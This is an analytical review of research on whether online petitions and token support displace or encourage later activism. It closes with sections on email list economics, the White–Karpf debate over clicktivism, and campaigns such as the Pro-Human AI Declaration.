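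| Writing a comment for an environmental group (2015) | Who had to write one, or whether writers heard that it had worked | Willingness to attend events, and signing a paper petition |
| Sharing an article about domestic violence (2019) | Whether people heard that sharing had a large or small impact | Further action at once, and activism for any cause over the next week |
| Taking a badge or writing a slogan for blood donation (2022) | Who received the request, and which motive they had just read about | Volunteering, plans to give blood and reported donations |

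### Showing support in public or in private

Kirk Kristofferson, Katherine White and John Peloza published the best-known experiments on slacktivism in 2014, in *The Nature of Slacktivism*. They gave some participants a pin to wear where others could see it, gave others a pin in a small envelope, and gave a control group nothing. They then asked for a more useful contribution, such as money. People who had shown their support in private helped more than people who had shown it in public. The researchers concluded that a public token satisfies the wish to make a good impression, while a private one leads people to think about their own values and then act on them.

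Because participants were randomly assigned to have an audience or not, this is evidence that an audience can matter. It doesn't show that token support reduces later effort. That would require people who had worn the pin to help less than people who never received one, and Moussaoui and colleagues point out that in two of the experiments, those who had given token support did not differ significantly from the control group. The results are consistent with private support raising later effort and public support leaving it roughly unchanged. A campaigner might therefore reasonably prefer to ask for private support, but would have no reason to regret having asked for public support.

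Daniel Lane and Sonya Dal Cin reported the reverse in 2018. In their study, people who shared a charity's video publicly on Facebook became more willing to volunteer than people who shared it anonymously. They had expected the public sharers to be less willing. They measured how much participants wanted to make a good impression, and this did not explain the difference.

Moussaoui and colleagues suspected that people's motives determine whether a small act of support reduces or increases later effort. In their three experiments on blood donation, participants first read a story about either helping an old person or trying to impress someone at a job interview. The stories were meant to put readers in a helpful or a self-promoting frame of mind.

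In the first experiment, a research assistant approached people sitting alone on a Swiss university campus and offered some of them a badge with the words "I support blood donation". She then asked everyone to volunteer a few hours for a publicity campaign. The analysis covered 184 people. After the story about helping, the badge multiplied the odds of volunteering by about four, but after the interview story it made no clear difference. A week later, 68% of the people who had taken a badge had never worn it.

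In the second experiment, 145 people took part online, and the small act, writing a slogan, had no detectable effect on plans to give blood. The third involved 154 people on campus shortly before a real blood drive. Among readers of the interview story, the odds of reporting a donation were a tenth as high for those who had written a slogan as for those who had not. The 95% confidence interval for this ratio, the range of values that fit the data reasonably well, runs from 0.01 to 0.93, so writing a slogan could have stopped nearly all donations or hardly any.

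When Moussaoui and colleagues combined the three experiments, the small act seemed to raise later support after the helping story and lower it after the interview story, but both estimates were compatible with no effect. The stories also barely changed people's motives. In the second experiment, readers of the interview story even scored slightly lower on the wish to impress people than readers of the other story. The idea that motives matter is plausible, but these experiments hardly test it.

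Signing an AI petition can be nearly private or very public. Someone who fills in a web form usually does so alone, and their name may appear among tens of thousands of others, where few acquaintances will see it. A well-known professor or actor near the top of the list has a large audience. If public support weakens later effort, the effect should be greatest among famous signers, whose main contribution is often the signature itself.

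### Believing that the small act worked

The clearest experimental evidence for slacktivism comes from Schumann and Klein, who worked with undergraduates at a Belgian university. In their first experiment, 76 students filled in a questionnaire and were then told that they belonged to an environmental group, supposedly because of their answers. They read the group's website, which Schumann had made up. Half of them also had to write a comment supporting the group, labelled with some personal details. Everyone then read that some companies wanted to build a highway through a planned nature reserve, and rated from 1 to 7 how willing they were to represent the group in a panel discussion about it. The students who had written a comment averaged 4.1 and the others 4.8, a gap of about half a standard deviation (a measure of how much individual answers vary). A second experiment with 59 students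 produced a gap of almost the same size.

Students who had written a comment did not feel better about themselves than the others, which counts against Morozov's account of "feel-good" activism. But they felt less responsible for supporting the group offline, and in the second experiment they thought it less important to contribute to its success. They seem to have done less because they thought they had already helped.

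To test this, Schumann and Klein ran a third experiment in which all 48 students wrote a comment. Half then read that their comment had secured the group's future and that the group could now create the reserve because more citizens would support it. The others read that a comment alone was not enough. Students who believed they had succeeded were less willing to join a demonstration (3.7 compared with 4.9). A paper petition also lay on each desk, and the researchers calculated that students who thought their comment had failed were about four times as likely to sign it.

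All three experiments randomly assigned the factor they tested, which makes them stronger evidence than a comparison between signers and non-signers. They are still a poor model of a petition campaign. The students had not chosen the group, and they wrote the comment because an experimenter told them to, so one of the main conditions for a consistency effect was missing. In the third experiment, doing less was also a sensible response, because people who hear that the reserve is safe have little reason to march for it.

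Schumann and Klein chose comments, rather than petitions, to represent slacktivism. They had first surveyed 620 Greenpeace supporters and found that people who often "liked" or posted things did not necessarily sign petitions often. They therefore treated petitions as a partly practical form of help, since Greenpeace uses the signatures for lobbying. The petition on the desk was one of the more useful acts that a comment was supposed to displace. Apart from that petition, they measured only what the students said, a few minutes later, that they would do for an invented group.

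Wilkins, Livingstone and Levine (2019), in *All click, no action?*, gave people more freedom and followed them for longer. They invited 143 people, mostly young women, to look at the website of a fictional campaign against domestic violence towards migrant women. They attached an eye tracker and a breathing sensor to each participant, both switched off, because people tend to answer more honestly when they think a machine can check their answers. Participants could share an article from the site on their own social media, and 36 did. The researchers then told some participants that sharing had a large impact on the campaign's success and told the others that it had a small one. They invited everyone to sign a petition, sign up for a demonstration or write to a member of parliament.

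People who had shared the article were less likely to do any of these things, with odds 0.41 times those of people who had not shared it. This is surprising, because one would expect people who cared more about the issue to do both. But participants chose whether to share, so sharing may not have caused the difference. For example, people who dislike posting about politics in front of their friends may have been more comfortable helping through the petition.

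A week later, the researchers asked participants which of 33 kinds of activism, from signing petitions to attending demonstrations, they had engaged in since for any cause. Among people who were already fairly active online and had been randomly assigned to hear that sharing had a large impact, sharers reported about 17% of the listed activities and non-sharers about 6%. These sharers also believed more strongly that their own contribution mattered (response efficacy), and this belief statistically explained part of the difference. Sharers who heard that their action had a small impact did no more than non-sharers. For people with little history of activism, sharing that was said to have a large impact seemed, if anything, to reduce later effort, but that difference was not statistically significant.

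Only 17 people both shared the article and heard that it had a large impact. "Fairly active" meant about 13 minutes a week on campaigning. The researchers also estimated scores for ten participants who never answered the later questionnaire. With numbers this small, a few unusually busy students could have produced the result.

If both sets of findings hold up, the difference may lie in what people were told. Schumann and Klein's students heard that the goal was within reach, whereas Wilkins and colleagues told people that their kind of action helped with a problem that obviously remained. People may do less when they think the job is finished and more when they think their own part counts. For an AI campaign, this would mean thanking signers for something specific their names helped achieve, such as a meeting with a legislator, while making clear that no treaty exists yet. No one has tested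 such messages on people who signed petitions or statements about AI.

### Replications of moral licensing

Much of the theory behind the experiments on token support comes from research on moral licensing, which has been hard to replicate. In 2009 Sonya Sachdeva and colleagues reported that people who had just written about their own good qualities gave less to charity, but each group had only 14 to 17 people. In *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect*, Blanken and colleagues (2014) repeated the work with 105, 150 and 940 people and found no licensing in any attempt.

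An older finding replicated more successfully. In 2001, Benoît Monin and Dale Miller reported that people who first rejected openly prejudiced statements were then more likely to favour a white or male candidate for a job. A large project across many laboratories, with 3,286 participants, found the same effect at about a sixth of its original size. The gap between the two groups' averages was 0.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.87 originally.

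Early meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, put the average licensing effect at about 0.3. But journals are more likely to publish experiments that find an effect, so the average of published results tends to be too high. When Niclas Kuper and Antonia Bott corrected for this in 2019, one method gave 0.18 and another gave −0.05, which indicates no licensing.

*No Evidence of Within-Domain Moral Licensing in the Environmental Domain* (2021) is more relevant to petitions than most licensing studies because it tests whether people who help a cause then do less for the same cause. The researchers published their plan in advance, then repeated an experiment in which one environmentally friendly act had supposedly made people less likely to perform another. They did not find the effect.

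Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, suggest that licensing largely disappears when experiments move from laboratories to the internet and nobody is watching, which would explain the failures. They think people earn a licence from others and not from themselves. They combined 115 experiments with 21,770 participants and had assistants rate how much of each participant's behaviour other people could see. After correcting for unpublished results, they found an effect size of 0.51 when others could see and −0.01 when they could not.

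This fits the finding by Kristofferson and colleagues that public supporters do less than private ones, and it would be reassuring for campaigns that collect names through web forms. But the experiments Rotella and colleagues compared differed in many ways besides the presence of an observer. They also searched for studies described as about licensing, so they left out most of the research in which people who had helped once helped again, much of which took place face to face. Freedman and Fraser's homeowners agreed to more with a visitor standing at the door, so being observed can't be enough to produce licensing.

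### How strong the foot-in-the-door effect is

The most useful summary for petitions, *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024), covers both lines of research. Ferguson and colleagues criticised earlier meta-analyses for including only experiments in which researchers had expected licensing. They gathered 217 effects from experiments in which a total of 31,242 participants did, remembered or imagined something good. Later behaviour did not change on average, but that average combines opposite results, which depended heavily on what researchers measured afterwards.

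Licensing, in which doing something good leads people to behave worse afterwards, appeared reliably only when the later act was a bad one, such as cheating or discriminating, with an effect size of 0.25. When researchers measured whether people did something good, they found no reliable licensing, and the small average difference was toward more help. People who had actually done something good, rather than imagined or recalled it, also tended to behave better afterwards. The closest parallel to a petition followed by a request to volunteer is a foot-in-the-door experiment with requests for help, and in those experiments a first request increased later helping, with an effect size of 0.44.

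If 20% of people would agree to a request with no preparation, an effect of 0.44 would raise that to about 36%. If only 2% would phone a legislator, as in the earlier example, it would raise that to a little over 4%. A petition with 1,000 signers would then lead to about 23 extra phone calls, whereas the slacktivism hypothesis predicts a loss of up to 20.

The true gain is probably smaller. All the unpublished experiments that Ferguson and colleagues found came from outside the foot-in-the-door literature, so their estimate for the technique relies only on published work, and half of those experiments had 74 participants or fewer. Among the failures to replicate, Moussaoui and colleagues cite a repeat of Freedman and Fraser's study conducted in Poland and Ukraine. Reviewers also disagree about what some of the original experiments found. Ferguson and colleagues cite Foss and Dempsey's 1979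 study of blood donation as a success, but Moussaoui and colleagues cite it as a failure, and its title includes the phrase "A Limiting Case".

Phoning a legislator is also harder than most of what researchers have asked volunteers to do in experiments. Signers of the gun petition were no more willing than others to protest or attend meetings, so the effect of a signature may disappear as the next request becomes more demanding. It may also disappear over time, but most of the experiments on token support ended within an hour.

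The timing of the second request may matter more than whether the first one was a petition. In 1999 Tanya Chartrand and colleagues reported that people were less likely than a control group to agree to a larger request when the same person made it immediately after a small one. With a delay of two days, or a different person asking, the usual foot-in-the-door effect returned. People asked again immediately may feel that they have just done this person a favour and that it is someone else's turn. The pattern is not universal, since Lee and Hsieh made their second request within minutes and still received more money. But a campaign such as Team Human, whose sign-up page links to a list of further actions, could easily test whether emailing that list two days later works better.

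## What online supporters do next outside the laboratory

Records of real campaigns can cover years, unlike most of the experiments. But supporters chose whether to join, so it is hard to tell how joining affected them.

### A million members and about 2,600 donors

*The Structure of Online Activism* (Lewis, Gray and Meierhenrich, 2014) draws on complete records of a Facebook campaign against the mass killings in Darfur, in western Sudan. Members joined through Causes, an application that let people support a cause, invite friends to it and donate. The campaign's page opened on 15 May 2007. By 27 January 2010 it had 1,174,612 members, who had given a total of $90,776. The average was just under eight cents each, close to the nine cents in Gladwell's article.

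Lewis and colleagues calculated participation rates only for the 1,085,463 members who had joined at least 300 days before the records ended, so that each had time to donate or recruit. Of these members, 99.76% never donated through the page. Of the roughly 2,600 who did, 95% gave only once. Recruiting was much more common. About 300,000 members (28%) recruited at least one other person, though nearly half of these recruited only one.

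A few members did a great deal, including one who recruited 1,196 people and another who gave $2,500. Lewis and colleagues recalculated the totals without the most influential 1% of members and everyone recruited through them, directly or indirectly. This removed 63% of the membership and 47% of the money. The calculation probably exaggerates how much depended on the 1%, because some of those recruits would have joined through another friend.

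Only 19% of members had found the page by themselves, but their odds of donating were about 3.6 times those of members recruited by a friend. Among recruits, the odds were about seven times as high if the recruiter had donated. Members who invited many people tended to bring in less generous ones. A recruit's odds of donating also rose by 0.5% for each day the recruiter had been a member before inviting them, or about 65% over 100 days. Lewis and colleagues suspect that people who wait choose more carefully whom to invite.

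The researchers concluded that Facebook had "conjured an illusion of activism". That is fair about money, but harsh given that more than a quarter of the group's members recruited somebody.

### Why a low donation rate need not mean displacement

In the earlier notation, the 0.24% is an estimate of *p*₁. The records contain only members, so they can't show *p*₀, the chance that the same people would have donated without joining. If most members would otherwise have done nothing for Darfur, joining didn't displace any other action on their part.

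A falling average can mislead in the same way. Suppose a campaign starts with 1,000 keen members, 50 of whom donate, and then attracts 99,000 casual ones, 100 of whom donate. The donation rate drops from 5% to 0.15%, although the number of donors has tripled and nobody is doing less than before. Donations and recruitment per member fell steeply in the Darfur group, but the records would look much the same whether early members lost interest or later members never had much.

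Lewis and colleagues thought it implausible that the low donation rate on Facebook merely reflected a general reluctance to give. They compared it with charities' postal appeals, which typically bring donations from 2% to 8% of recipients. The Save Darfur campaign itself raised more than $1 million by post in the 2008 financial year. The average Facebook donation, $29, was about as large as a typical postal one.

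The comparison is useful to a fundraiser, but it doesn't establish displacement. Charities choose whom to write to, and a letter asks for money directly, whereas many members of the Facebook group had only accepted a friend's invitation. Some members may have donated by post, which Lewis and colleagues could not see. The number of donors also matters, not just the rate. At a response rate of 5%, a charity would have to write to about 52,000 people to get as many donors as the group did.

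Lewis and colleagues also suggest that the rate was low because people feel less responsible when they know many others could help. The page displayed its number of members, so potential donors could see that a million others might give instead. If this is right, a petition's counter could discourage donations even while it attracts signatures. The researchers did not test the idea, which would require showing the total to some members and hiding it from others.

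### Asking followers to sign and share

In *When Treatments are Tweets*, Coppock, Guess and Ternovski (2015) worked with the League of Conservation Voters, a US environmental group, to run two randomized experiments on its Twitter followers. The group tweeted a link to a petition against tax breaks for oil companies in February 2014, and to a petition for limits on carbon emissions from power plants that July. Each time, Coppock and colleagues randomly chose some followers to also receive the link in a private message, which called them either valuable "followers" or valuable "organizers".

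| What people received | Signed in February | Signed in July |
|---|---|---|
| Public tweet only | 0 of 3,687 | 0 of 3,495 |
| Tweet and private message to "followers" | 59 of 1,500 (3.9%) | 114 of 2,498 (4.6%) |
| Tweet and private message to "organizers" | 50 of 1,500 (3.3%) | 107 of 2,514 (4.3%) |

Nobody signed after the public tweet alone. Many followers probably never saw that single tweet, so a longer public campaign might have done better. Private messages worked better, but only about one recipient in 25 signed, even though they all followed an environmental group and signing took very little effort.

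After people signed, the researchers showed a random subset of them a link for tweeting the petition to their followers. In July, 50 of the 111 signers who saw the link tweeted about the petition (45%), compared with 11 of the 110 who did not see it (10%). Signers were far more willing to take another step than their unprompted behaviour suggested. The same could be true of the Darfur group, so it would help to know how often its members were asked to donate before concluding that they were unwilling.

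The word "organizers" had no clear effect on signing, but it seemed to make people less likely to share the petition. Coppock and colleagues suggest that the label seemed inaccurate to people who had only followed an account, or that it reminded them how much work organising is.

Sharing sometimes brought in more signatures. In July, people who followed a signer whom the researchers had shown the link were 2 percentage points more likely to sign than people who followed other signers. Coppock and colleagues treat this result with caution because they detected no effect in February. The estimates appear sound, since *Errata on Coppock, Guess and Ternovski (2016)* reports that the archived data reproduce all of them. Evidence from Change.org also suggests that petitions that start out alike can end up with very different totals. *A Field-Experimental Study of Emergent Mobilization in Online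 Collective Action* (2015) reports that what happens while a petition spreads affects its final count, even after allowing for the organisers' strategy and the number of initial signers.

Nobody in the tweet-only groups retweeted the group's public message, though doing so should have suited supporters who mainly wanted an effortless way to look good. Coppock and colleagues find this hard to reconcile with the slacktivism hypothesis. But it is weak evidence against displacement. Everyone who saw the sharing link had already signed, so there was no comparison with people who hadn't, and a tweet requires even less effort than a petition. The two experiments don't show whether signers later gave money or went to a meeting.

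### How low-activity users widen an audience

Supporters who never donate can still spread news. In *The Critical Periphery in the Growth of Social Protests*, Barberá, Wang and colleagues (2015) measured how much such supporters add to that spread on Twitter. Their largest collection has about 30 million messages from 2.9 million users during the 2013 protests in Istanbul, which began as a sit-in against building plans for Gezi Park and grew into mass demonstrations against the government. Two smaller collections cover the Occupy movement and Spain's Indignados around an international day of protest in May 2012.

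The researchers sorted users into layers according to who had retweeted whom. They first removed everyone with only one such connection, and repeated this until all remaining users had at least two. The people removed form the outermost layer. Doing the same with two connections, then three, and so on eventually leaves a small core of users connected to many others who are themselves well connected. In the Gezi network, this core had the highest share of people who had tweeted from the area around the park.

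Barberá and colleagues then added up the followers of the users in each layer and called the result *reach*. Removing the five outermost layers of the Gezi network would have cut reach by slightly more than half, and the number of messages by less. Removing the three outermost layers of the Occupy and Indignados networks also cut reach by about half.

Users had about the same number of followers on average in every layer of the Gezi network, and the two outermost layers contained 53% of all users. Any group that large would have had roughly half the followers. Barberá and colleagues themselves argue that the power of these users lies in their numbers. But reach counts a follower more than once if several users share them, and it doesn't show whether anyone read the messages, let alone joined a protest because of them.

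Barberá and colleagues ran the same analysis on tweets about the 2014 Academy Awards and about raising the US minimum wage. In both cases, less connected users wrote a much larger share of the messages, and there was no clear division between a committed core that produced news and everyone else who passed it on. Most AI petitions are more like the minimum wage debate, a year-long argument about policy, than like the Gezi protests. Turkish protesters also had a special need for ordinary supporters to spread the news, because a major news channel showed a documentary about penguins while police confronted the crowds.

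People who sign an online petition widen its audience only if they also tell others about it, so the link inviting them to share it may matter more to an organiser than the form they sign.

### What surveys can and can't show

Most other evidence comes from surveys that ask people what they do online and offline. People who do more of one usually do more of the other. *Social media use and participation* (Boulianne, 2015), a meta-analysis of 36 studies, found that more than 80% of the estimates were positive, but only half were statistically significant. *Young people, digital media and engagement* (Boulianne and Theocharis, 2018) reviewed research on young people and found a very strong relationship between online political acts, such as signing petitions, and offline ones. A summary of the same work, *Young people, digital media and participation in civic and political life* (2019), adds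 that fewer than 3% of 942 estimates were significantly negative. Participation was related to what people did online, but not to how many hours they spent there.

Counting positive estimates shows a relationship's direction but not its size. In a 2011 Georgetown University survey reported in Noland's *Social Media Activists*, people who supported causes in low-effort ways were twice as likely as others to volunteer and four times as likely to contact a political representative, but no more likely to donate. Noland's own survey of 503 students also found a strong link between online support and traditional activism, although 90% of the students were in their first year and 83% were women.

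A ratio of four to one can arise even if signing has no effect. In a hypothetical population, 10% of people are interested in politics. Half of them sign a petition and 20% of them attend a meeting, and neither act influences the other. Among everyone else, 5% sign and 1% attend. Then 11% of signers attend a meeting, compared with 2% of non-signers. Signers are more than five times as likely to attend, only because interested people are more likely to do both.

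Researchers can ask about political interest and adjust for it. *The Civic and Political Significance of Online Participatory Cultures among Youth Transitioning* cites a 2009 meta-analysis in which Boulianne found that little relationship between internet use and political behaviour remained after such adjustments. The meta-analysis covered internet use in general, and the link with openly political acts such as petitions may be more robust.

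Panel studies, which question the same people repeatedly, offer a better test because they show which activity came first. Let *P* be a person's offline participation and *D* their use of digital media, with 1 and 2 marking an earlier and a later survey. In simplified form, researchers estimate

*P*₂ = *a* × *P*₁ + *b* × *D*₁

*D*₂ = *c* × *D*₁ + *d* × *P*₁.

If online activity draws people into politics, *b* is positive. If it displaces offline activity, *b* is negative. If people who are already active take their politics online, *d* is positive.

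Oser and Boulianne (2020), in *Reinforcement effects between digital media use and political participation*, combined 279 estimates from 38 panel studies and found better support for a positive *d* than for a positive *b*. Boulianne had noted in 2015 that panel studies were less likely than one-off surveys to find a positive link. So a large part of the correlation probably comes from activists who go online, which weakens the defenders' case that it shows petitions recruit people. It doesn't support the slacktivism hypothesis either, since that requires a negative *b*. Both conclusions apply to petitions only loosely, because "digital media use" also covers reading news and discussing politics. Panel studies can also mislead if something else, such as an approaching election, affects the two activities at different times.

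Greijdanus, de Matos Fernandes and colleagues (2020), in *The psychology of online activism and social movements*, reviewed a wider range of research and called the evidence for slacktivism mixed, though most studies found a positive relation between online and offline activism. One reason they give is that posts can mobilise other people for a protest. Surveys that compare each person's online activity only with their own offline activity may therefore miss part of the benefit.

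Online supporters don't seem unusually resigned, either. In *How political efficacy relates to online and offline political participation*, Oser et al. (2022) combined 48 studies covering 51,860 respondents in 28 countries. People's belief that they could take part in politics and influence it was about as closely linked to online participation as to offline participation, though Oser et al. had expected a weaker link online.

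### Differences between causes, organisations and periods

People who already belong to a group seem to do more for it. Projects21's *It's more than just a click* (2015) describes a survey in which the most committed Greenpeace supporters took the most low-effort actions for the organization online. Those who took such actions more often also had stronger intentions to act offline. The review *Social movements and collective behavior* cites three meta-analyses confirming that people who identify with a group are more inclined to protest on its behalf.

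One argument is that committed supporters are the most likely to slack off. According to *Does Committing to Green Goals Always Lead to Impactful Action?*, people who see themselves as environmentalists want to feel that they live up to the name, and posting about the environment may give them that feeling too early. The Greenpeace survey can't rule this out, because the same supporters might have intended to do even more if they had posted less. But it also provides no evidence that posting reduces what they do, which the theory needs.

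What online supporters do next also depends on the cause and its political setting. Boulianne's 2015 meta-analysis suggested that social media use had minimal impact on participation in election campaigns, whereas Greijdanus and colleagues emphasise its role in protest. They also warn that governments can see online activism, which makes repression easier in countries where protest is dangerous.

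Results over time appear to conflict. The Darfur group gained 64% of its members and raised 59% of its money in its first seven and a half months, then grew more slowly. Spiro and Monroy-Hernández, in *Shifting Stakes* (2016), followed Twitter activity during a student movement in Mexico and protests over bus fares in Brazil, and found that individuals were prominent at first but gave way to organisations as the movements dwindled. Yet in the panel studies, positive effects were more common when surveys were further apart. Oser and Boulianne, in their summary *Using digital media reinforces inequalities in political participation* (2020), describe the link from participation to digital media use as even stronger over periods longer than six months.

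The two patterns are compatible, because the panels measure whether people remain politically active in general, while the campaign records cover only one cause. A person can take part in politics throughout their life and still lose interest in Darfur within months.

### What might carry over to AI

None of these researchers followed people who had signed anything about AI. The warnings about interpretation are the part of this research that applies best to AI petitions and statements. Signers who volunteer more than non-signers may simply have cared more beforehand, and a low donation rate among signers does not show that signing replaced donating.

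The likely size of any effect is harder to transfer to AI campaigns. Environmental campaigners can offer supporters established groups, marches and things to change in their own lives. AI campaigns are new and have few local groups, so in most towns a worried signer has no obvious meeting to attend. Signing therefore has little other activity to displace, but it can also do less good because signers have few next steps to take. The positive correlations come largely from settings where volunteering, boycotts and protests were already familiar options.

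Fridays for Future, the school-strike movement for the climate, lost its main offline action during the Covid-19 lockdown. *The COVID‐19 pandemic and young people's civic engagement* summarises a study of its Barcelona branch, whose tweets surged while interactions on Twitter declined. This is weak evidence that online activity may hold people's attention less well without events to organise around, because the pandemic changed so much else.

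AI campaigns also have less shared identity to draw on. Steve Bannon and Susan Rice can sign the same sentence about superintelligence without feeling part of the same movement, as presumably can many ordinary signers. Pacing the Frontier is an exception because its signers work in the same companies and often know one another, which gives them the kind of close ties that Gladwell thought online activism lacked.

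Applying the older rates to the Statement on Superintelligence shows roughly how uncertain the outcome is. If its 134,015 signers behaved like members of the Darfur group, about 320 would donate. If they responded like people who receive letters from charities, between 2,700 and 10,700 would. The higher figures are optimistic because charities choose whom to write to, whereas the signers were self-selected. Unlike the Darfur rate, these figures assume that the organiser contacts every signer to ask for a donation.

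## Petitions as a way to build contact lists

Online petitions collect signers' email addresses, which organisers can then use to ask for money or time. MoveOn, a progressive group in the United States, did much to make this kind of list building common. Its founders set it up in 1998, a year after selling a software company for $13.8 million, as Micah White recounts in *Clicktivism*. Their first petition asked Congress to censure President Bill Clinton and "move on" to other business. By 2009 MoveOn had an email list of over 4.5 million people, according to the political scientist David Karpf (2009), and it had spent more than $90 million in the 2008 election year.

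### From a news story to a donation

Campaign staff usually write a short petition on a story already in the news, email it to their list and ask supporters to pass it on. Newcomers who sign join the list. Staff then ask them, on the next page or in an email a few days later, to share the petition, donate or come to an event. The donations pay for the staff and advertising behind the next petition. Avaaz has run campaigns like this in many countries since 2007. Change.org opened the method to outsiders by letting anyone start a petition.

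Petitions can appear very soon after the events they respond to. Civic Shout is a network where causes publish petitions to gain supporters. In November 2026, its front page, *Where activists and progressive causes stand together*, carried a two-day-old petition for Senate Democrats, who had just won a majority, to hold a contested election for leader.

Email makes this cheap, since emailing a million people costs little more than emailing a thousand. These groups have small staffs and few offices, and they bring in temporary helpers for big campaigns, according to notes on snurb.info from a talk about them.

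The same notes describe how the groups test their appeals. Staff write two versions of an email, perhaps with different subject lines, and send each to a random part of the list. A few hours later they send the more successful version to everyone else. This is called A/B testing. It is a real randomized experiment, but it usually measures only what people click on that day.

Members of older advocacy groups generally paid dues. Newer groups count anyone on their email list as a member, as Karpf explains in *Disruptive Hybridity* (2014), and raise money through appeals tied to the news. Membership totals have therefore become very large and hard to interpret. In November 2026, Change.org's home page, *Change starts here*, invited visitors to join 595,904,332 people, about one-fourteenth of the world's population. The page doesn't explain whom it counts, but the total is almost certainly higher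 than the number of people active on the site.

### What a new contact is worth

Organisers judge a contact list by a few standard figures. The table gives each one a value for a worked example. The open rate is the middle of a range that White gives without a source, and the average gift comes from the Facebook campaign on Darfur. The other values are invented but plausible.

| Figure | Meaning | Value in the example |
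|---|---|---|
| Cost per new contact (*c*) | Recruitment spending divided by the number of people it adds to the list | $1.50 |
| Open rate (*o*) | Share of recipients who open an email | 15% |
| Action rate (*a*) | Share of those openers who do what the email asks, in this case donate | 0.5% |
| Average gift (*g*) | Money raised divided by the number of gifts | $29 |
| Unsubscribe rate (*u*) | Share of recipients who leave the list after an email | 0.2% |

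Suppose a group spends $15,000 on advertising a petition and gains 10,000 contacts. Its first request for money reaches 1,500 people who open it, of whom seven or eight donate, and raises about $220. That is *o* × *a* × *g*, or 2.2 cents per contact. Each later email raises slightly less because some people have left. After *k* emails, the total per contact is

*o* × *a* × *g* × (1 − (1 − *u*)^*k*) ÷ *u*.

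Fifty emails bring in about $1.04 per contact, and the group doesn't recover the $1.50 it spent on each contact until the 75th email. At one email a week, that takes almost a year and a half.

The group could email more often, but annoyed readers unsubscribe. If 2% left after each email instead of 0.2%, the total could never exceed 2.2 cents ÷ 0.02, or about $1.09, so the petition would lose money.

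Real lists yield very different amounts. Members of the Darfur group gave just under eight cents each in more than two and a half years, while MoveOn spent about $20 per address on its list in 2008. The comparison is rough, since one figure is income and the other is spending, 2008 was an election year, and some of MoveOn's money may have come from a few large donors. But these differences can't easily explain a gap of about 250 times. An address seems to be worth very little until an organisation uses it.

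Groups may calculate an action rate from all recipients or only from people who opened the email, and in the example the first method gives a rate less than a sixth as high as the second. Open rates have become unreliable. Senders usually count an email as opened when it loads a tiny invisible image, but since 2021 Apple's mail program has been able to load these images even if nobody reads the message.

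### White's complaint about marketing metrics

In an essay in *The Guardian* in August 2010, White criticized MoveOn's whole way of working. He argued that advocacy groups had adopted marketing software that tracks every email opened and link clicked, and that the rates were so low that groups kept them secret. To raise them, he wrote, staff tested subject lines and chose whatever appealed most widely. To keep participation up, they asked "less and less of their members", and activism shrank to a series of petitions about current events.

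He also thought the damage spread beyond the groups' own lists. Supporters who saw petition after petition achieve nothing would conclude that all activism was useless, and large organisations would crowd out local ones that knew their communities better. As a warning, he cited TckTckTck, a climate campaign that advertised 17 million members and was a project of Havas, one of the world's largest advertising companies.

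White doesn't mention it, but there is a statistical reason to take the central complaint seriously. Suppose 4% of recipients sign a petition, roughly the rate among the environmental group's followers who got a private message in the Twitter experiments by Coppock and colleagues. To have an 80% chance of detecting that one version does a fifth better than another (4.8% against 4%), at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, staff must send each version to about 10,000 people. To detect the same relative difference in donations when 0.24% of people give, as in the Darfur group, they need about 180,000 people per version. Few groups have lists that large, so most may never learn which text finds more donors or volunteers, though they can quickly learn which one collects more signatures. Staff who follow their test results will therefore tend to improve the easy requests, even if nobody has decided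 to ask less of members.

### Karpf's reply, and what the evidence supports

Ben Brandzel, who was running campaigns for President Obama's political organisation, answered White within days. In *The case for online organising* (2010), he objected that White had misrepresented the work, and he called good online organising indispensable to "serious people-power".

Karpf answered, also in 2010, with six months of messages he had collected from 70 progressive American organisations, according to The Journalist's Resource's *Online political mobilization and advocacy groups*. Of the 836 messages that asked members to do something, only 202 (24%) were email petitions. The groups were twice as likely to ask people to attend a local rally or host a house party as to contact a federal agency. Karpf concluded that critics had looked at email in isolation from a group's other tactics.

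In an interview with The Journalist's Resource, David Karpf called the usual criticism of online petitions a false dichotomy. He said that online petitions don't change the world by themselves, but paper ones didn't necessarily either, and an organiser can do more with the list an online petition generates. His book *The MoveOn Effect* (2012) develops the point at length. MoveOn and similar groups used email to raise money and to bring people together in their own towns.

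Karpf also defended the testing that White despised. A group that sends different messages to parts of its list finds out within hours what its members respond to. Doing the same by post would take far more time and money. In *Analytic Activism* (2016), he described this testing as a form of listening, but accepted that small groups have too few members to test on and that some valuable tactics are hard to measure.

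Karpf's count is the best evidence on either side. It contradicts White's claim that activism had become a series of petition drives, at least for these groups in that half-year. White's main charge was that requests were becoming less demanding over time, and testing that would take counts from several years. The count also doesn't show what members did in response, since a group may invite its whole list to a rally and have only a handful of people turn up.

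The count gives little support to White's worry about tired supporters, at least for single groups. The average organisation sent about two requests for action a month, 18 of the 70 sent less than one message a month, and six sent nothing at all. Someone on ten average lists would still get about 20 requests a month. *Moving beyond clicktivism*, an essay from another activist group, The Rules, blames the flood of petitions on many organisations copying the same early successes, and reports growing scepticism about what they promise.

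White offers no evidence that disappointed signers give up on activism, and surveys that follow people over time do not show that online activity generally reduces offline activity. His claim that 80% to 90% of members rarely open emails is plausible but unsourced. If it is right, MoveOn's list of 4.5 million still included at least 450,000 people who did open them, which is a large audience for a political group.

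The claim about listening is only partly convincing. A test shows which of two texts, both written by staff, more people click on. It can't show whether members would have preferred a different campaign, and people who have stopped opening the emails don't affect the result. Groups that want to know what members think can survey them, as MoveOn has done.

### Ekō's several versions of one appeal

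The Pro-Human AI Declaration applies this model to AI. It contrasts a "race to replace" people with AI tools that would extend what people can do. Seven of its 33 principles fall under the first heading, on keeping humans in charge. Besides the ban on superintelligence and the off-switch, they include independent review of highly autonomous systems before anyone develops them, and a rule against designing systems that can copy themselves or resist shutdown. The other headings cover concentrated power, the human experience, personal liberty and the responsibility of AI companies.

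Ekō, which gathers the public's signatures, has also endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*. According to Ekō's *Stop the Race to Replace Humans* (2026), the people behind the declaration asked for help making it the largest public campaign on AI in history. Ekō promises to deliver the result to policymakers and company executives.

Visitors to this main page see very little of the declaration. The page blames billionaires such as Elon Musk and Sam Altman for treating the world as a laboratory, and mentions surveillance, addicted children, propaganda and energy bills. It warns of "runaway AI", but superintelligence is mentioned only in the declaration, which visitors have to open through a link.

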